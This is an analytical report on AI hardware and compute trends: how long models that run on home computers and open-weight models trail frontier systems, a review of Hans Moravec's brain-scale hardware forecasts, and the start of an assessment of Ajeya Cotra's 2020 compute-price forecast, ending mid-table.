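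Better small models account for most of this catching up, because home hardware improved little over the period. The top consumer card's memory grew by only a third, from 24 to 32 gigabytes. Google's Gemma 2, with 27 billion parameters, scored slightly higher on LM Arena in June 2024 than the version of GPT-4 from a year earlier. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4 has 1.8 trillion parameters, a number OpenAI has never confirmed. If that estimate is right, the memory needed for this level of performance at 4 bits per parameter fell from about 900 gigabytes to 13.5 gigabytes in a year, much faster than memory prices have ever fallen.

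The lag is longest on LM Arena, which is consistent with Epoch AI's warning that developers are more likely to tune small models for particular benchmarks. But small models were gaining about 125 points a year there, compared with 80 for frontier models, so the gap was closing. The study may also overstate what home computers can do, because its hardware limits assume 4-bit models, while the scores come from leaderboards and developers, who generally test models at higher precision.

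### The home lag in 2026

Epoch AI has not updated the study, but its Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmarks, allows a rough check. Alibaba's Qwen 3.5 Flash, a hosted version of a model with 35 billion parameters, came out in February 2026 and scored 144.9. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro had reached 144.6 in March 2025, according to Epoch AI's record of the frontier, so the small model was about 11 months behind. The interval around Qwen 3.5 Flash's score runs from 141 to 151, so the lag could be anywhere from about 3 to 14 months.

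The lag is shorter on SWE-bench Verified, a coding test in which models try to fix real software faults. Alibaba's Qwen3.6-27B scored 77.2 percent in April 2026, according to the small blog Neoteric (2026). Anthropic had announced the same score for Claude Sonnet 4.5 seven months earlier. But by April, Anthropic's best public model had reached 87.6 percent.

Both results fit a lag of a year or less, but they date from the first four months of 2026, and the best models have improved a lot since then. The top ECI score was about 157 in February. By October, two models had scored above 166, according to Mantell and Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*. For the lag to stay the same, models that run on home computers would need to have gained about ten points since February.

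Ahmad Osman, a practitioner, expects a longer wait. At a 2026 conference, he predicted that in roughly 18 months, or late 2027, a model running on one RTX 5090 would match GLM-5.2, a large open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai (AI Engineer, 2026). GLM-5.2 was several months behind the frontier when it came out in June, so the model on the RTX 5090 would trail the frontier by around two years in total. Osman called the forecast conservative.

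The hardware needed to keep up has become more expensive, even if the lag has not grown. In August 2025, Epoch AI put the price of an RTX 5090 at less than $2,500, well under half its price in mid-November 2026. Cheaper machines can run models of this size, but more slowly. Voltgrid News' *Qwen3.8 27B Under $6,000* (2026) reports tests of a newer Alibaba model on several small desktop computers. A $4,000 machine from Corsair was the fastest for a single user, at 19.8 tokens per second.

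A laptop can also run a strong model if it has enough memory and the model uses only a fraction of its parameters at a time. Neoteric reports that a version of Qwen3.6 with 35 billion parameters, 3 billion of them in use at a time, runs in 22 gigabytes of memory. The MacBook Air's memory bandwidth of 153 gigabytes per second would limit such a model to about 94 tokens per second, and would limit a 27-billion-parameter model that uses all its parameters for every token to about 10. Actual speeds are lower and depend on the software. Tom's Hardware's *Benchmarking Qwen 3.8 27B on RTX 5090 and beyond* found that a large memory could not make up for severe software bottlenecks.

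### How far open-weight models trail closed ones

News reports often give a shorter lag of about three months, but that figure is for open-weight models of any size, including ones that need a server. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, calculated it by finding the first day a public closed model scored at least as high as an open-weight model on the Artificial Analysis Progress Index. On 3 December 2026, the leading open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese company Moonshot, was 93 days behind, and the best American one, Amazon's Ergo, was 177.

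The gap depends on the day of the comparison. Kimi K3.1 Pro was only 64 days behind when its weights came out on 4 November, and the gap then grew by a day each day because no better open-weight model appeared. Companies may also have reached these scores earlier with models they had not released.

Lags in cybersecurity are longer. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* compared Z.ai's GLM-5.3 with closed models in October. A few months earlier, AISI, the UK's AI Security Institute, had found GLM-5.2 four months behind on narrow tasks and seven months behind on longer exercises. AISI had measured lags of 6 to 10 months for earlier models, so the gap has narrowed by its measurements. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) compared the length of the tasks that open and closed models can complete.

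| Published | Measure | Source | Lag (months) |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | ECI, average | Epoch AI | 3 |
| May 2026 | ECI, average since January | Epoch AI | 4 |
| Mid-2026 | Cybersecurity | AISI | 4–7 |
| September 2026 | Length of tasks | Mozilla | 4.4 |
| October 2026 | Cybersecurity | Barry | 6–7 |
| December 2026 | Progress Index, best model | Raschka | 3 |

A company with a server can use these lags to estimate when it can run a model of a given strength, but they are of little use for households. Ergo has 1.1 trillion parameters, so at 4 bits per parameter it needs 550 gigabytes of memory, which would cost about $11,600 at November prices. Evidence from early 2026 suggests that a household with one good graphics card was about 7 to 11 months behind the frontier, roughly twice the lag of the best open-weight models.

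### Wider access and a moving frontier

Pilz and colleagues argue that cheaper computing spreads existing capabilities and also helps the largest spenders reach new ones first. In their model, hardware prices determine how many operations a budget buys, and the quality of the algorithms determines how much performance those operations produce. As hardware gets cheaper and algorithms improve, a given level of performance costs less each year (the "access effect") and a given budget buys more performance (the "performance effect"). In their example, training an image classifier to 93 percent accuracy cost more than $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021.

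Suppose one company spends $1 billion on training, another spends $10 million, and each dollar becomes three times as effective every year. The smaller company reaches the larger one's present level in 4.2 years. By then the larger company has also improved by a factor of 100, so it still has 100 times as much effective computing. If the larger company also quadruples its budget every year while the smaller one's stays fixed, the smaller company falls behind by almost another seven months every year.

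Fourfold annual growth is realistic. According to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, Anthropic's spending on computing is growing fourfold a year and OpenAI's threefold. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing in the third quarter of 2026.

Each open-weight model that Raschka lists matched a score that a closed model had reached at least two months earlier, which supports the argument about which developers reach a capability first. Nathan Lambert, who writes the newsletter Interconnects, similarly describes open models as being in "perpetual catch-up", because closed models keep making more valuable tasks possible. Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 is good evidence of the access effect. It came within two ECI points of GPT-5 less than six months after GPT-5's release. Epoch AI's estimates suggest that training it took about one-eleventh as many operations as training GPT-5, although the GPT-5 estimate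 is speculative.

But the lags have not grown as the example with a fixed budget would suggest. Open-weight developers have raised their own budgets, and they learn from published methods and from the closed models' outputs. For households, the main reason, as Pilz and colleagues point out, is that a developer that releases a model's parameters lets everyone else skip the cost of training. Nobody with one graphics card could have trained Qwen3.6-27B. The home lag of less than a year therefore depends on a few companies, most of them Chinese, continuing to give such models away. If they stopped, home users would keep the models they had, but the lag would grow by a month every month.

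The difference in ability can also grow while the lag in months stays the same. Epoch AI found that the frontier has risen by 14 ECI points a year since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024, compared with 6 for models without reasoning. A ten-month lag equals about 12 points at the faster rate and 5 at the slower one. How much this matters depends on the task. Pilz and colleagues note that programs for reading handwritten digits have been more than 99 percent accurate since the early 2000s, so being ahead brings little benefit there. In trading or law, where models may compete directly, a small lead can bring most of the reward.

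The lag is the time available to prepare for dangerous capabilities. Pilz and colleagues suggest that the leading companies use it to find and repair weaknesses before others can exploit them. In cybersecurity, they have had about half a year, which may not be enough. A report summarised in Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* found that GLM-5.3 turned Firefox security fixes into working attacks, at roughly $1,000 each, before users had received the updates. Epoch AI's *Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025* (2025) concluded from the home-computer study that any frontier capability would probably be widely available and unrestricted in less than a year. The study supports this only for scores on four benchmarks.

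### Scores and real work

Public benchmarks probably make open-weight models look closer to the frontier than they are. *How far behind are open models?*, a 2026 analysis of 17 benchmarks, found them 4 to 6 months behind on tests whose questions are public, but 8 to 10 months behind on private ones. Developers can tune a model to questions they have seen, on purpose or by accident. If this also affects the scores of small models that run on home computers, their apparent lag of 7 to 11 months would really be a year or more.

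*Local Qwen isn't a worse Opus, it's a different tool* (Ellis, 2026) describes using Qwen models with 27 and 35 billion parameters in a small software business. The professional graphics card paid for itself in two or three months. But Ellis rejects the common claim that these models are nearly as good as Anthropic's Claude Opus, and still doesn't trust them to work unsupervised. They invented facts and got stuck in endless loops, most often when compressed to fit a consumer card.

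Bartlett's *A 27B for your 12 GB card. It lost one field* (2026) measured the effect of even heavier compression. Bonsai 2 27B is a version of Qwen3.8 27B compressed to 7.2 gigabytes, or about 2 bits per parameter, so it fits on a 12-gigabyte card such as the RTX 3060, which sells for about $300 used. It ran 1.8 times as fast as the 4-bit version but got 12 of 47 items right on one test, compared with 19 for the 4-bit version. All the lost points came from one field of the answer, so the damage may be narrow, but the sample is small.

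### Many agents, and rented machines

A home computer that can run one copy of a model well may still be too slow for a team of AI agents. In tests reported by Voltgrid News, the best home machine for eight simultaneous requests generated 40 tokens per second in total, or 5 for each request. A thousand agents working at 20 tokens per second each would need 500 such machines. The lag is therefore much longer for running many agents than for a single conversation, and it depends more on the price of bandwidth and arithmetic than on whether the model fits in memory.

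Most people use models through services in data centres rather than at home. These services often run the newest public models, so for their users the lag is close to zero and what matters is the price. Renting is also cheaper because a data centre can keep its machines busy and serve many users at once. If the $4,000 Corsair computer lasts three years and generates text day and night for one user, the hardware costs about $2 per million tokens. If its owner uses it for only an hour a day, that rises to about $51. Home machines make more sense for people who need privacy, have no reliable connection, or have enough work to keep the machine running.

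### The price of a fixed level of performance

The price of using AI at a fixed level of performance has fallen much faster than the price of hardware. In *The Price of Progress*, Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2026) calculated what it cost to run whole benchmarks on different models between April 2024 and November 2025. Among the models that offered the best value, the cost of reaching a given score on science, mathematics and programming tests fell by a factor of 5 to 10 per year. The programming estimate is the least certain because it rests on only 21 data points. Across all models, prices fell little more than half as fast.

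Gundlach and colleagues cite a higher estimate from Epoch AI, that prices fall by a factor of 10 to 1,000 a year at equal performance. It is higher partly because it uses the price per token and starts a year earlier, in April 2023. Newer models often write long chains of reasoning, so the price of an answer does not fall as much as the price per token. The cost of completing a benchmark is a better guide to what users pay.

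Gundlach and colleagues attribute about a threefold fall in price per year to better algorithms. To estimate this, they looked only at open-weight models, which many companies can host and sell at thin margins, and then removed the effect of cheaper hardware. If hardware price-performance improves by 41 percent a year, better algorithms and hardware together would cut prices about fourfold a year, and stronger competition would account for most of the rest of the fall. Their data end before GPU rents rose in 2026, but even the roughly fourfold rise in the B200's short-term rent would cancel less than a year of progress at the slower rate of a fivefold fall per year.

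The cost of running the best models on these benchmarks, by contrast, rose between 3-fold and 18-fold a year, because the models were larger and reasoned for longer. In one extreme case, OpenAI spent about $3,000 per task to run its o3 model on ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles. Scores on GPQA-Diamond improve about half as fast when the cost is held constant. Someone with a fixed budget still gets a better model every year, but its scores rise more slowly than the headline scores.

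## Hans Moravec's forecasts of affordable brain-scale hardware

Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, spent more than three decades estimating when a computer with the processing power of a human brain would become cheap. His best-known paper on the question, *When will computer hardware match the human brain?* (Moravec, 1998), put that power at 100 million MIPS, or 100 trillion instructions per second, and predicted that a $1,000 machine would provide it in the 2020s. Nvidia's GeForce RTX 5090, which went on sale in 2025, can do about 100 trillion operations per second, and its list price was about $1,000 in 1998 dollars. The memory Moravec thought such a machine would need still costs more than $1 million.

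### From the retina to the whole brain

Moravec started from the retina, the layer of nerve cells at the back of the eye, because biologists understood what it computes and roboticists had written programs that did similar work. About a million nerve fibres leave the retina, each carrying a signal about edges or movement in one small patch of the image. The retina processes roughly ten images a second. A robot vision program needed about 100 instructions to detect one edge or movement.

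1 million detections × 100 instructions × 10 images per second = 1 billion instructions per second, or 1,000 MIPS

The brain, at 1,500 cubic centimetres, has about 100,000 times the volume of the retina. Moravec multiplied 1,000 MIPS by that ratio to get 100 million MIPS.

This multiplication is the weakest step because it assumes that all nerve tissue does the same amount of computing per cubic centimetre. By Moravec's figures, the retina has 100 million neurons and the brain 100 billion, so scaling by the number of neurons instead would give only 1 million MIPS.

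Moravec's estimate of 100 million MIPS is for an efficient program that does the brain's work. Simulating the brain's cells would need far more computing power. Spread over 100 billion neurons, 100 million MIPS is 1,000 instructions per neuron per second. Moravec accepted that this was probably too little to simulate a neuron, which can produce 1,000 precisely timed pulses per second. The program would instead have to reproduce the combined function of about a thousand neurons at a time.

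Moravec checked his estimate for the brain against IBM's chess machine Deep Blue, whose search he valued at about 3 million MIPS, a thirtieth of the brain figure. He found it plausible that Garry Kasparov could apply a thirtieth of his brainpower to chess, but nobody had measured that fraction, and a later program beat a world champion with much less computing. If each position is counted as the same number of instructions, the PC that beat Vladimir Kramnik in 2006 ran at the equivalent of 128,000 MIPS. By Moravec's reasoning, Kramnik would have been using about one part in 800 of his brain.

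### The memory and the $1,000 price

Moravec estimated the brain's memory separately from its speed. The brain has about 100 trillion synapses, the connections between neurons, and each can be in a number of distinguishable states. He allowed one byte for each, or 100 million megabytes in total. Combined with his speed estimate, this gives one megabyte per MIPS, the ratio he had found in computers since the 1940s. A machine with this ratio takes about a second to run through its memory once. Moravec thought buyers kept the ratio steady because they spent each extra dollar on whichever of speed or memory was holding them back. Apple's early Macintoshes all ran at half a MIPS. The first had an eighth of a megabyte and seemed fast but could run only small programs. The last had four megabytes and was intolerably slow for programs that filled its memory.

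Moravec based the $1,000 price on an economic argument. The largest supercomputers of 1998 could already do a few million MIPS, and he expected their successors to pass the brain's level within ten years. But he saw no reason to use a $20 million machine to imitate one person when people are cheaper and only a supercomputer can do large physical simulations. He thought machines with human abilities would make economic sense once the computers serving as their brains cost about $1,000.

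Moravec put the computing available to an AI program in 1998 at 500 MIPS. Reaching 100 million MIPS would take a 200,000-fold increase, or 17.6 doublings. He reckoned that computer performance was then doubling every 12 months, and at that rate computers would reach that level in about 2016. At the 18-month doubling time of the 1980s, they would reach it in 2024, and at the two-year doubling time of earlier decades, in 2033. His forecast of the 2020s therefore allowed for some slowing.

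### Four decades of revisions

In *Robot Predictions Evolution* (Moravec, 2004) he described how the numbers had changed.

| Period | Operations per second | How he got the figure | Machine and date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early 1970s | 1 trillion | Switching operations in the brain and in circuits | A million linked chips, for a few billion dollars, in about ten years |
| Mid-1980s | 10 trillion | Retina, scaled by neuron count | $10,000 computer by 2020 or 2030 |
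| 1990s | 100 trillion | Retina, scaled by volume | $1,000 computer by about 2030 |

At the end of the 1970s, Moravec also expected a supercomputer to reach the requirement in about 20 years if AI received as much effort as weapons research. He later scaled from the retina to the brain by volume instead of neuron count, because neurons in the brain tend to be much larger than those in the retina. The neuron counts in the 1998 paper would give a requirement of 1 trillion, so his 1980s figure of 10 trillion must have used other counts or included some further allowance.

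Between the 1980s and the 1990s, Moravec made his target a hundred times harder by requiring ten times the speed for a tenth of the price, yet the forecast date hardly moved. He explained this by a faster fall in the cost of computing during the 1990s. The forecast deserves some suspicion because its requirement and growth rate both changed by large factors and it still ended at about 2030, though he gave a reason for each change.

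Moravec last revised his forecast in 2009. Grace (2015), writing for the research group AI Impacts, quotes him as saying that cost and size reductions had "abated" since 1990, that a home computer now had about 10,000 MIPS, and that closing the gap would take 20 or 30 years. That moved the date to between 2029 and 2039. Grace took the remark to mean that computing was getting cheaper more slowly, but knew of no evidence for a slowdown. Moravec may have meant the price of a whole computer. In *Power and Presence* (Moravec, 1998), a chapter of his book *Robot*, he had written that the cost of the machines used in AI research reached its lowest point in 1990 and that their power rose instead. At 10,000 MIPS, the remaining gap was 10,000-fold, and closing it in 20 to 30 years would require home computers to double in speed every 1.5 to 2.3 years.

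The figure of 10,000 MIPS also left out graphics processors. The Foresight Institute's essay of the same year included them, and averaged Moravec's last two estimates to get about 32 trillion operations per second. Reaching that speed would have taken 16 graphics cards, which would have cost $8,000 in total at the prices the essay gave.

### Scoring the forecast of speed

The RTX 5090 has a 32-bit peak of 105 trillion FLOP/s. Consumer prices roughly doubled between 1998 and 2025, so its list price of $1,999 was about $1,025 in 1998 dollars. By this measure, the forecast came true in 2025, in the middle of the decade Moravec had named. By mid-November 2026, the card's price had risen to about $3,200 in 1998 dollars, roughly three times Moravec's target of $1,000. His target was also for a complete computer, while these prices cover only the card.

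The version from the 1980s came true much earlier. In March 2011, two Radeon HD 6990 cards with a combined peak of 10.2 trillion FLOP/s cost $1,400. That was a seventh of the price Moravec had allowed, at least nine years before his date.

An instruction and a FLOP are different units, however, and converting between them moves the date. Grace used a formula that Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom had fitted to existing computers in 2008:

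millions of FLOP/s = 2.3 × MIPS^0.89

The formula converts Moravec's 100 million MIPS to 30 trillion FLOP/s, about the peak speed of the GeForce RTX 3080, a $699 graphics card from 2020. But the formula describes ordinary computers, which can run any program at close to their rated speed, while a graphics card reaches its peak only when thousands of arithmetic units perform the same operation at once. Measured in ordinary instructions per second, home computers are still far from Moravec's figure. If all 24 cores of Intel's desktop chip of March 2026 ran at 5.5 GHz and completed five instructions per cycle, the chip would reach 660,000 MIPS, less than 1 percent of that figure.

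The graphics card is nevertheless the fairer comparison for edge detection, the calculation Moravec started from. Detecting edges means repeating one short calculation at every point of an image, which is the kind of work graphics processors do best. It is unknown whether the rest of the brain's work can be divided in the same way, but neural networks now do much of that work in software, and they consist mostly of multiplications that can be.

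The choice of number format widens the range further. Nvidia's V100 passed 100 trillion operations per second in 16-bit matrix arithmetic in 2017, but it was priced for data centres. The $3,999 DGX Spark of 2025 runs 4-bit arithmetic at ten times the speed Moravec thought necessary.

Moravec was wrong about how computers would become faster. He expected components that work by quantum interference to begin replacing conventional ones on chips within about a decade, and perhaps to speed up progress, but they did not. He also discounted articles from 1996 that listed heat among the coming obstacles, because engineers had overcome a similar list in the 1970s. Heat stopped the growth of clock rates in 2004, and the gain he had predicted came from putting thousands of slow arithmetic units on one chip.

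### The memory that did not arrive

One hundred terabytes of memory cost $1.14 million in July 2026 (about $560,000 in 1998 dollars) at the lowest retail price, $11.41 per gigabyte. Even in September 2025, before the shortage had raised retail prices much, it would have cost $375,000.

This part of the forecast was as well founded as the rest when Moravec made it. In 2000 the same memory would have cost $110 million. If its price had kept falling at the long-run rate of 36 percent a year, it would have reached $1,000 in about 2026. At the slower rate of decline since 2010, the price would take another 39 years from July 2026 to reach Moravec's target. He also expected memory chips to hold tens of billions of bits within another decade, but the leading DRAM chip of 2014 held 8 billion.

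Speed and memory therefore stopped growing in proportion, and the rule of one megabyte per MIPS failed. The table shows each machine's memory in bytes divided by its peak operations per second. Under Moravec's rule, this ratio should be about 1.

| Machine | Operations per second | Memory | Bytes per operation per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cray-2 (1985) | 1.9 billion | 2 gigabytes | 1.05 |
| ASCI Red (1997) | 1.8 trillion | 594 gigabytes | 0.33 |
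| Radeon HD 4850 (2008) | 1 trillion | 0.5 gigabytes | 0.0005 |
| GeForce RTX 5090 (2025) | 105 trillion | 32 gigabytes | 0.0003 |

Moravec had mentioned exceptions, including video processors, which have many MIPS per megabyte. AI now runs on graphics cards, which belong to this group.

For work with text and code, Moravec's memory estimate of 100 terabytes was too high by a factor of at least a hundred. At 4 bits per parameter, Amazon's model Ergo needs about 1/180 of that memory, and the 27-billion-parameter models that run on home computers need far less. The brain has about 90 times as many synapses as Ergo has parameters, though the two are only loosely comparable.

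Moravec's estimate of the computing speed needed to do a brain's work looks too high. A 27-billion-parameter language model does about 54 billion operations per token. At 20 tokens per second, faster than anyone talks, that is 1.1 trillion operations per second, about 1 percent of his estimate. But such models don't control a body, as a brain does, and they make mistakes that a competent person would not.

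### Thirty years at 1 MIPS

Moravec argued that AI had achieved so little by the 1990s because its programs ran on computers that were too slow. He estimated that general computer power grew a hundred-thousandfold between 1960 and 1990, while the power available to a single AI program stayed at about 1 MIPS because researchers kept moving to cheaper machines of the same speed.

| Period | Typical price of an AI research machine | Example |
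|---|---|---|
| Mid-1960s | $10 million | Large mainframes |
| 1970s | $1 million | PDP-10 |
| Early 1980s | $100,000 | VAX |
| Late 1980s | $10,000 | Sun-3 workstation |
| 1990 | $1,000 | Low-end personal computer |

The prices up to the late 1980s come from *Power and Presence*. The 1998 paper gives a lower 1960s price of a few million dollars for machines with a good fraction of a MIPS. After the Soviet Union launched the first satellite in 1957, the American government paid for large computers as insurance against another surprise. Funding then shrank as the early programs disappointed and the Vietnam War ended, while the number of research groups grew. Stanford's AI laboratory got a 1.5-MIPS machine in the late 1970s as a gift from the manufacturer. Moravec added that some researchers also stayed with small machines out of habit and because they still felt that the early computers should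 have been powerful enough.

The computing available to a project is its budget multiplied by the computing a dollar buys. From the mid-1960s to 1990, computing per dollar rose about 10,000-fold, but AI projects' budgets fell by as much, so the computing available to each project stayed about the same. A forecast made in 1965 from computer prices alone would have been far too high, predicting AI programs with thousands of MIPS by 1990. Since 2012, spending on hardware has grown much faster than operations per dollar, so prices alone would have predicted much less computing for AI than it received.

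Moravec's evidence that hardware was the obstacle came partly from robot vision. With 1 MIPS a program could follow a white line, with 10 MIPS a more complex patch of grey, and with 100 MIPS a road. Finding objects in a cluttered bin took about an hour at 10 MIPS, so he estimated that doing it at a useful speed would require 10,000 MIPS. In another field, the theorem-proving program EQP ran for five weeks on a 50-MIPS computer in 1996 and proved a conjecture that mathematicians had failed to settle for sixty years. The same run would have taken almost five years on a 1-MIPS machine, and few laboratories would have waited that long. At 100 million MIPS it would take about a second and a half.

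Computer companies lent chess programmers their best machines for the publicity, so chess can be compared with the rest of AI over the same decades. Chess programs improved from a rating of about 800 in 1956 to more than 2,700 in 1997, while most of AI stood still. This only partly supports Moravec, because better software accounted for perhaps half of the gain, and chess benefits more than most tasks from searching through possible moves. The machine translation projects of the 1950s failed despite having some of the largest computers of their day. Those computers had less than 1 MIPS, however, so Moravec could reply that they were not a fair test.

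### Other estimates of the brain

Estimates of the brain's computing power differ by many orders of magnitude, partly because researchers have tried to answer different questions. John McCarthy, Moravec's doctoral adviser, thought existing machines were sufficient and the field needed theoretical breakthroughs. Marvin Minsky, another founder of AI, held a similar view, which the Foresight Institute expressed as the speed of a top PC in 2007. Ray Kurzweil estimated 10^16 operations per second. The Foresight Institute reached the same figure by multiplying 100 billion neurons by 10,000 connections each and 100 firings per second, then dividing the result by ten because the brain rarely works at full capacity. Sandberg and Bostrom asked what emulating a brain would require at several levels of biological detail.

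The most careful survey is Joseph Carlsmith's 2020 report for the foundation Open Philanthropy. Carlsmith compared several methods, including ones that start from the retina, and concluded that 10^15 FLOP/s is more likely than not to be enough to perform tasks as well as a brain, given the right software. He put the chance of needing more than 10^21 FLOP/s below 10 percent. The table shows the list price of enough RTX 5090s to meet each estimate, excluding the computers and network around them.

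| Estimate | Operations per second | Price in graphics cards |
|---|---|---|
| McCarthy, 1-MIPS machines | 10^6 | Less than a cent |
| Minsky | 10^11 | $2 |
| Moravec, 1970s to 1990s | 10^12–10^14 | $19–$1,900 |
| Carlsmith, main range | 10^13–10^17 | $190–$1.9 million |
| Kurzweil | 10^16 | $190,000 |
| Sandberg and Bostrom, firing of neurons | 10^18 | $19 million |
| Sandberg and Bostrom, electrical detail | 10^22 | $190 billion |
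| Sandberg and Bostrom, cell chemistry | 10^25 | $190 trillion |

Moravec's final figure is inside Carlsmith's main range, towards the low end. The top of that range is 10,000 times the bottom. If price-performance grew by 41 percent a year, hardware that meets the top estimate would become affordable 27 years after hardware that meets the bottom one, so even a perfect forecast of hardware prices would leave the date uncertain by that much.

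These brain estimates describe how much computing would be enough if someone knew the right program, so they are probably not requirements either. A better method than the brain's could need less computing, and a worse one could need more. Grace described two extremes. In one, the brain's methods are simple to find, so human-level AI arrives as soon as the hardware does. In the other, the brain depends on algorithmic secrets that no affordable amount of hardware can replace. She thought that most possibilities lay in between, which made the years around the hardware date an unusually likely time for human-level AI.

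Grace also tested the first extreme, that hardware is nearly all that matters. In 2015, the 30 trillion FLOP/s that Moravec estimated would have cost about $3 an hour, less than most workers. If his estimate had been right and hardware had mattered that much, AI would already have been replacing people. It wasn't, so at least one of those assumptions was false.

Grace also disagreed with the $1,000 threshold. A computer that does work worth $50 an hour around the clock for three years earns about $1.3 million, so a buyer should be willing to pay roughly $1 million for it. That is a thousand times Moravec's price, and it brings the date forward by a bit more than a decade. Grace's view was closer to what happened. AI companies used hardware worth billions of dollars without waiting for $1,000 machines, because one data centre can serve millions of customers.

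### Running a model and training it

Moravec's estimate covers the computing that a mind uses while it works, but not the computing needed to train it. GPT-5.5 Pro raised this omission in *30 Questions for Hans Moravec* (Gwern, 2026). Moravec had recognized the distinction in 1998, when he wrote that a robot's skills could come from computers at the factory, "maybe supercomputers with 1,000 times the power" of the robot's own, and that manufacturers would then copy the results into many cheap machines.

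This describes how companies develop AI now, but the factor of 1,000 was too small. A factory machine with 1,000 times Moravec's brain estimate does 10^17 operations per second. At that speed, the 10^26 operations that MIT FutureTech assumed for one of Anthropic's Claude Opus models would take 32 years. Finishing in 100 days requires about 116,000 times the brain estimate. If that estimate is roughly right, current methods also learn far less efficiently than people, since a brain would do only about 10^23 operations in 30 years.

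The omission of training costs matters less when many people share them. If a million people split the cost of a $105 million training run, each pays $105, and when they can afford the model depends on the price of the hardware to run it. Moravec's forecast is about that date. It is of little use for predicting when the first such model would exist, because that depended on companies being willing to pay for training.

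### Views of the forecast in 2026

Moravec gave an interview in April 2026, after many years of rarely speaking in public. 虎嗅网's *40年前他最早预测对了AI的发展，最近他终于又说话了* (2026), a Chinese account of the interview, reports that he thought AI was broadly on course and would not take much longer. He attributed his foresight partly to luck. He admitted that he had made a large error in expecting engineers to write advanced AI as modules with abilities they had designed. He had not believed in neural networks, although Geoffrey Hinton was developing them along the same corridor at Carnegie Mellon. Because networks learn their abilities from data, Moravec now doubts that people can specify a machine's motives as he once assumed.

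Handley (2026) reported in August, in *La sorprendente predicción de Hans Moravec sobre la inteligencia artificial*, that Moravec's ideas were again part of the debate about the future of AI. Gwern, a writer on AI, called the 1988 forecast "remarkably accurate" and described it as 10 trillion operations per second for $1,000 by the 2030s, though Moravec himself gave the price as $10,000. Even at Gwern's price, the two graphics cards of 2011 met the target about twenty years early, since their $1,400 was worth little more than $1,000 in 1998 money. The 1988 forecast was therefore much too cautious about the price of arithmetic. Gwern's praise better fits Moravec's broader claim that AI would advance once researchers had enough computing.

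Robots are further behind Moravec's forecasts. Platt (1995) reported in *Superhumanism* that Moravec expected versatile robots capable of complex work by 2010 and robots with human-level intelligence by 2040. The versatile robots had not arrived by 2010. In the 2026 interview, Moravec said that his household's latest robot vacuum cleaner was the first to do what he had expected of one in the 1980s.

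## Ajeya Cotra's 2020 forecast of computing prices and spending

Moravec tried to predict when a single buyer could afford brain-scale hardware. Ajeya Cotra, then a researcher at Open Philanthropy, tried to predict when anyone at all could afford to train a transformative AI, one that would change the world about as much as the Industrial Revolution did. She therefore had to forecast budgets as well as prices. Her *Draft report on AI timelines* (2020) put the chance that someone could afford this by 2050 at about 46 percent. Her price forecast came close to what it actually cost to rent computing in 2025, but her timeline now looks much too late, mostly because of other inputs to the forecast.

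### How the model works

The first half of the model estimates how many operations the training would take with 2020 methods. Because nobody knew the number, Cotra used six guesses drawn from biology, which she called anchors. One of the lowest is the computing a human brain does before adulthood, and the highest is all the computing animal brains did during evolution. Epoch AI explains that Cotra divided 90 percent of the probability among the anchors and kept 10 percent for the possibility that all of them were far too low.

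The second half estimates how much computing the biggest spender can afford in a given year:

affordable computing = dollars spent × FLOP per dollar × gain from better algorithms

A gain in algorithms counts as extra computing because it lets the same operations achieve more. The table works through 2025 and 2040.

| | 2025 | 2040 | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spending on the largest training run | $1 billion | $100 billion | 100× |
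| FLOP per dollar | 4 × 10^17 | 2.6 × 10^19 | 64× |
| Gain from algorithms since 2020 | 4× | 256× | 64× |
| Affordable computing, in 2020 terms | 1.6 × 10^27 | 6.6 × 10^32 | 410,000× |

The probability for 2040 is the share of Cotra's distribution that lies below the last figure in that column. In the algorithm row, the operations needed for a task halve every 2.5 years, while Cotra used halving times from 2 to 3.5 years, depending on the anchor. According to *Transformative AI and Compute* (2021), each of the three factors in the model grows at a steady rate at first and then levels off, but the table leaves out this leveling off.

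### The price forecast

Cotra started from about 10^17 FLOP per dollar in 2020, roughly what a customer got by renting an Nvidia V100 for $1 an hour and running it at a third of its peak speed (125 trillion FLOP per second × 3,600 seconds ÷ 3 = 1.5 × 10^17). She expected the price of computing to halve every 2.5 years, which gives 4 × 10^17 FLOP per dollar in 2025, and set a ceiling of 10^24. At that pace, FLOP per dollar would reach the ceiling in about 2078, but her curve flattens and reaches it only around 2100.

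To check that such gains were plausible, Cotra listed possible sources of a 144-fold improvement over about 20 years. More efficient transistors would contribute a factor of 3 and chips designed for deep learning a factor of 6. The remaining factor of 8 would come from making the same chips more cheaply. If designs changed more slowly, makers could spread their research costs over more units, lower their prices and produce on a larger scale, so prices could keep falling even if the technology stalled. Since the forecast, however, new designs have arrived quickly and shortages have raised the price of old ones.

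Cotra called the price forecasts "the most likely to be knowably mistaken" of all her estimates. In 2022 she found three faults in the starting figure. The V100 was already being replaced in 2020 by the A100, which offered two to three times as much computing per dollar. Large companies paid two to three times less than the rental price she had used. Developers had learned to run chips at about half of their peak speed instead of a third. Together these corrections amount to a factor of about nine, and the forecast for 2025 rose to 3.8 × 10^18.

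### The superforecasters' prices

The Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament on existential risks from June to October 2022. Its 169 participants included 80 superforecasters, people with an unusually good record in earlier forecasting contests. Three of its questions, on hardware prices, the cost of the largest AI experiment and the efficiency of training image classifiers, correspond to inputs to Cotra's model. Hadshar, writing with the institute, converted the answers into Cotra's units. The superforecasters' median forecast was 7 × 10^17 FLOP per dollar at the end of 2024, with the price of computing halving every 4.1 years from then to 2050. Their range of halving times ran from 2.6 years at the optimistic end to 7.5 years at the pessimistic end. Computing would be about 1,000 times cheaper in 2050 than in 2025 if its price halved every 2.5 years, but only about 70 times cheaper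 if it halved every 4.1 years.

Scoring both forecasts requires counting the operations a customer can actually get. The next table uses Cotra's original assumption that chips run at a third of their peak 16-bit speed, and divides that speed by what customers paid to rent them. The May 2023 price is the lowest cloud rate recorded in *Transformative AGI by 2043 is &lt;1% likely* (Allyn-Feuer and Sanders, 2023).

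| Forecast or price | FLOP per dollar |
|---|---|
| Cotra in 2020, for 2025 | 4 × 10^17 |
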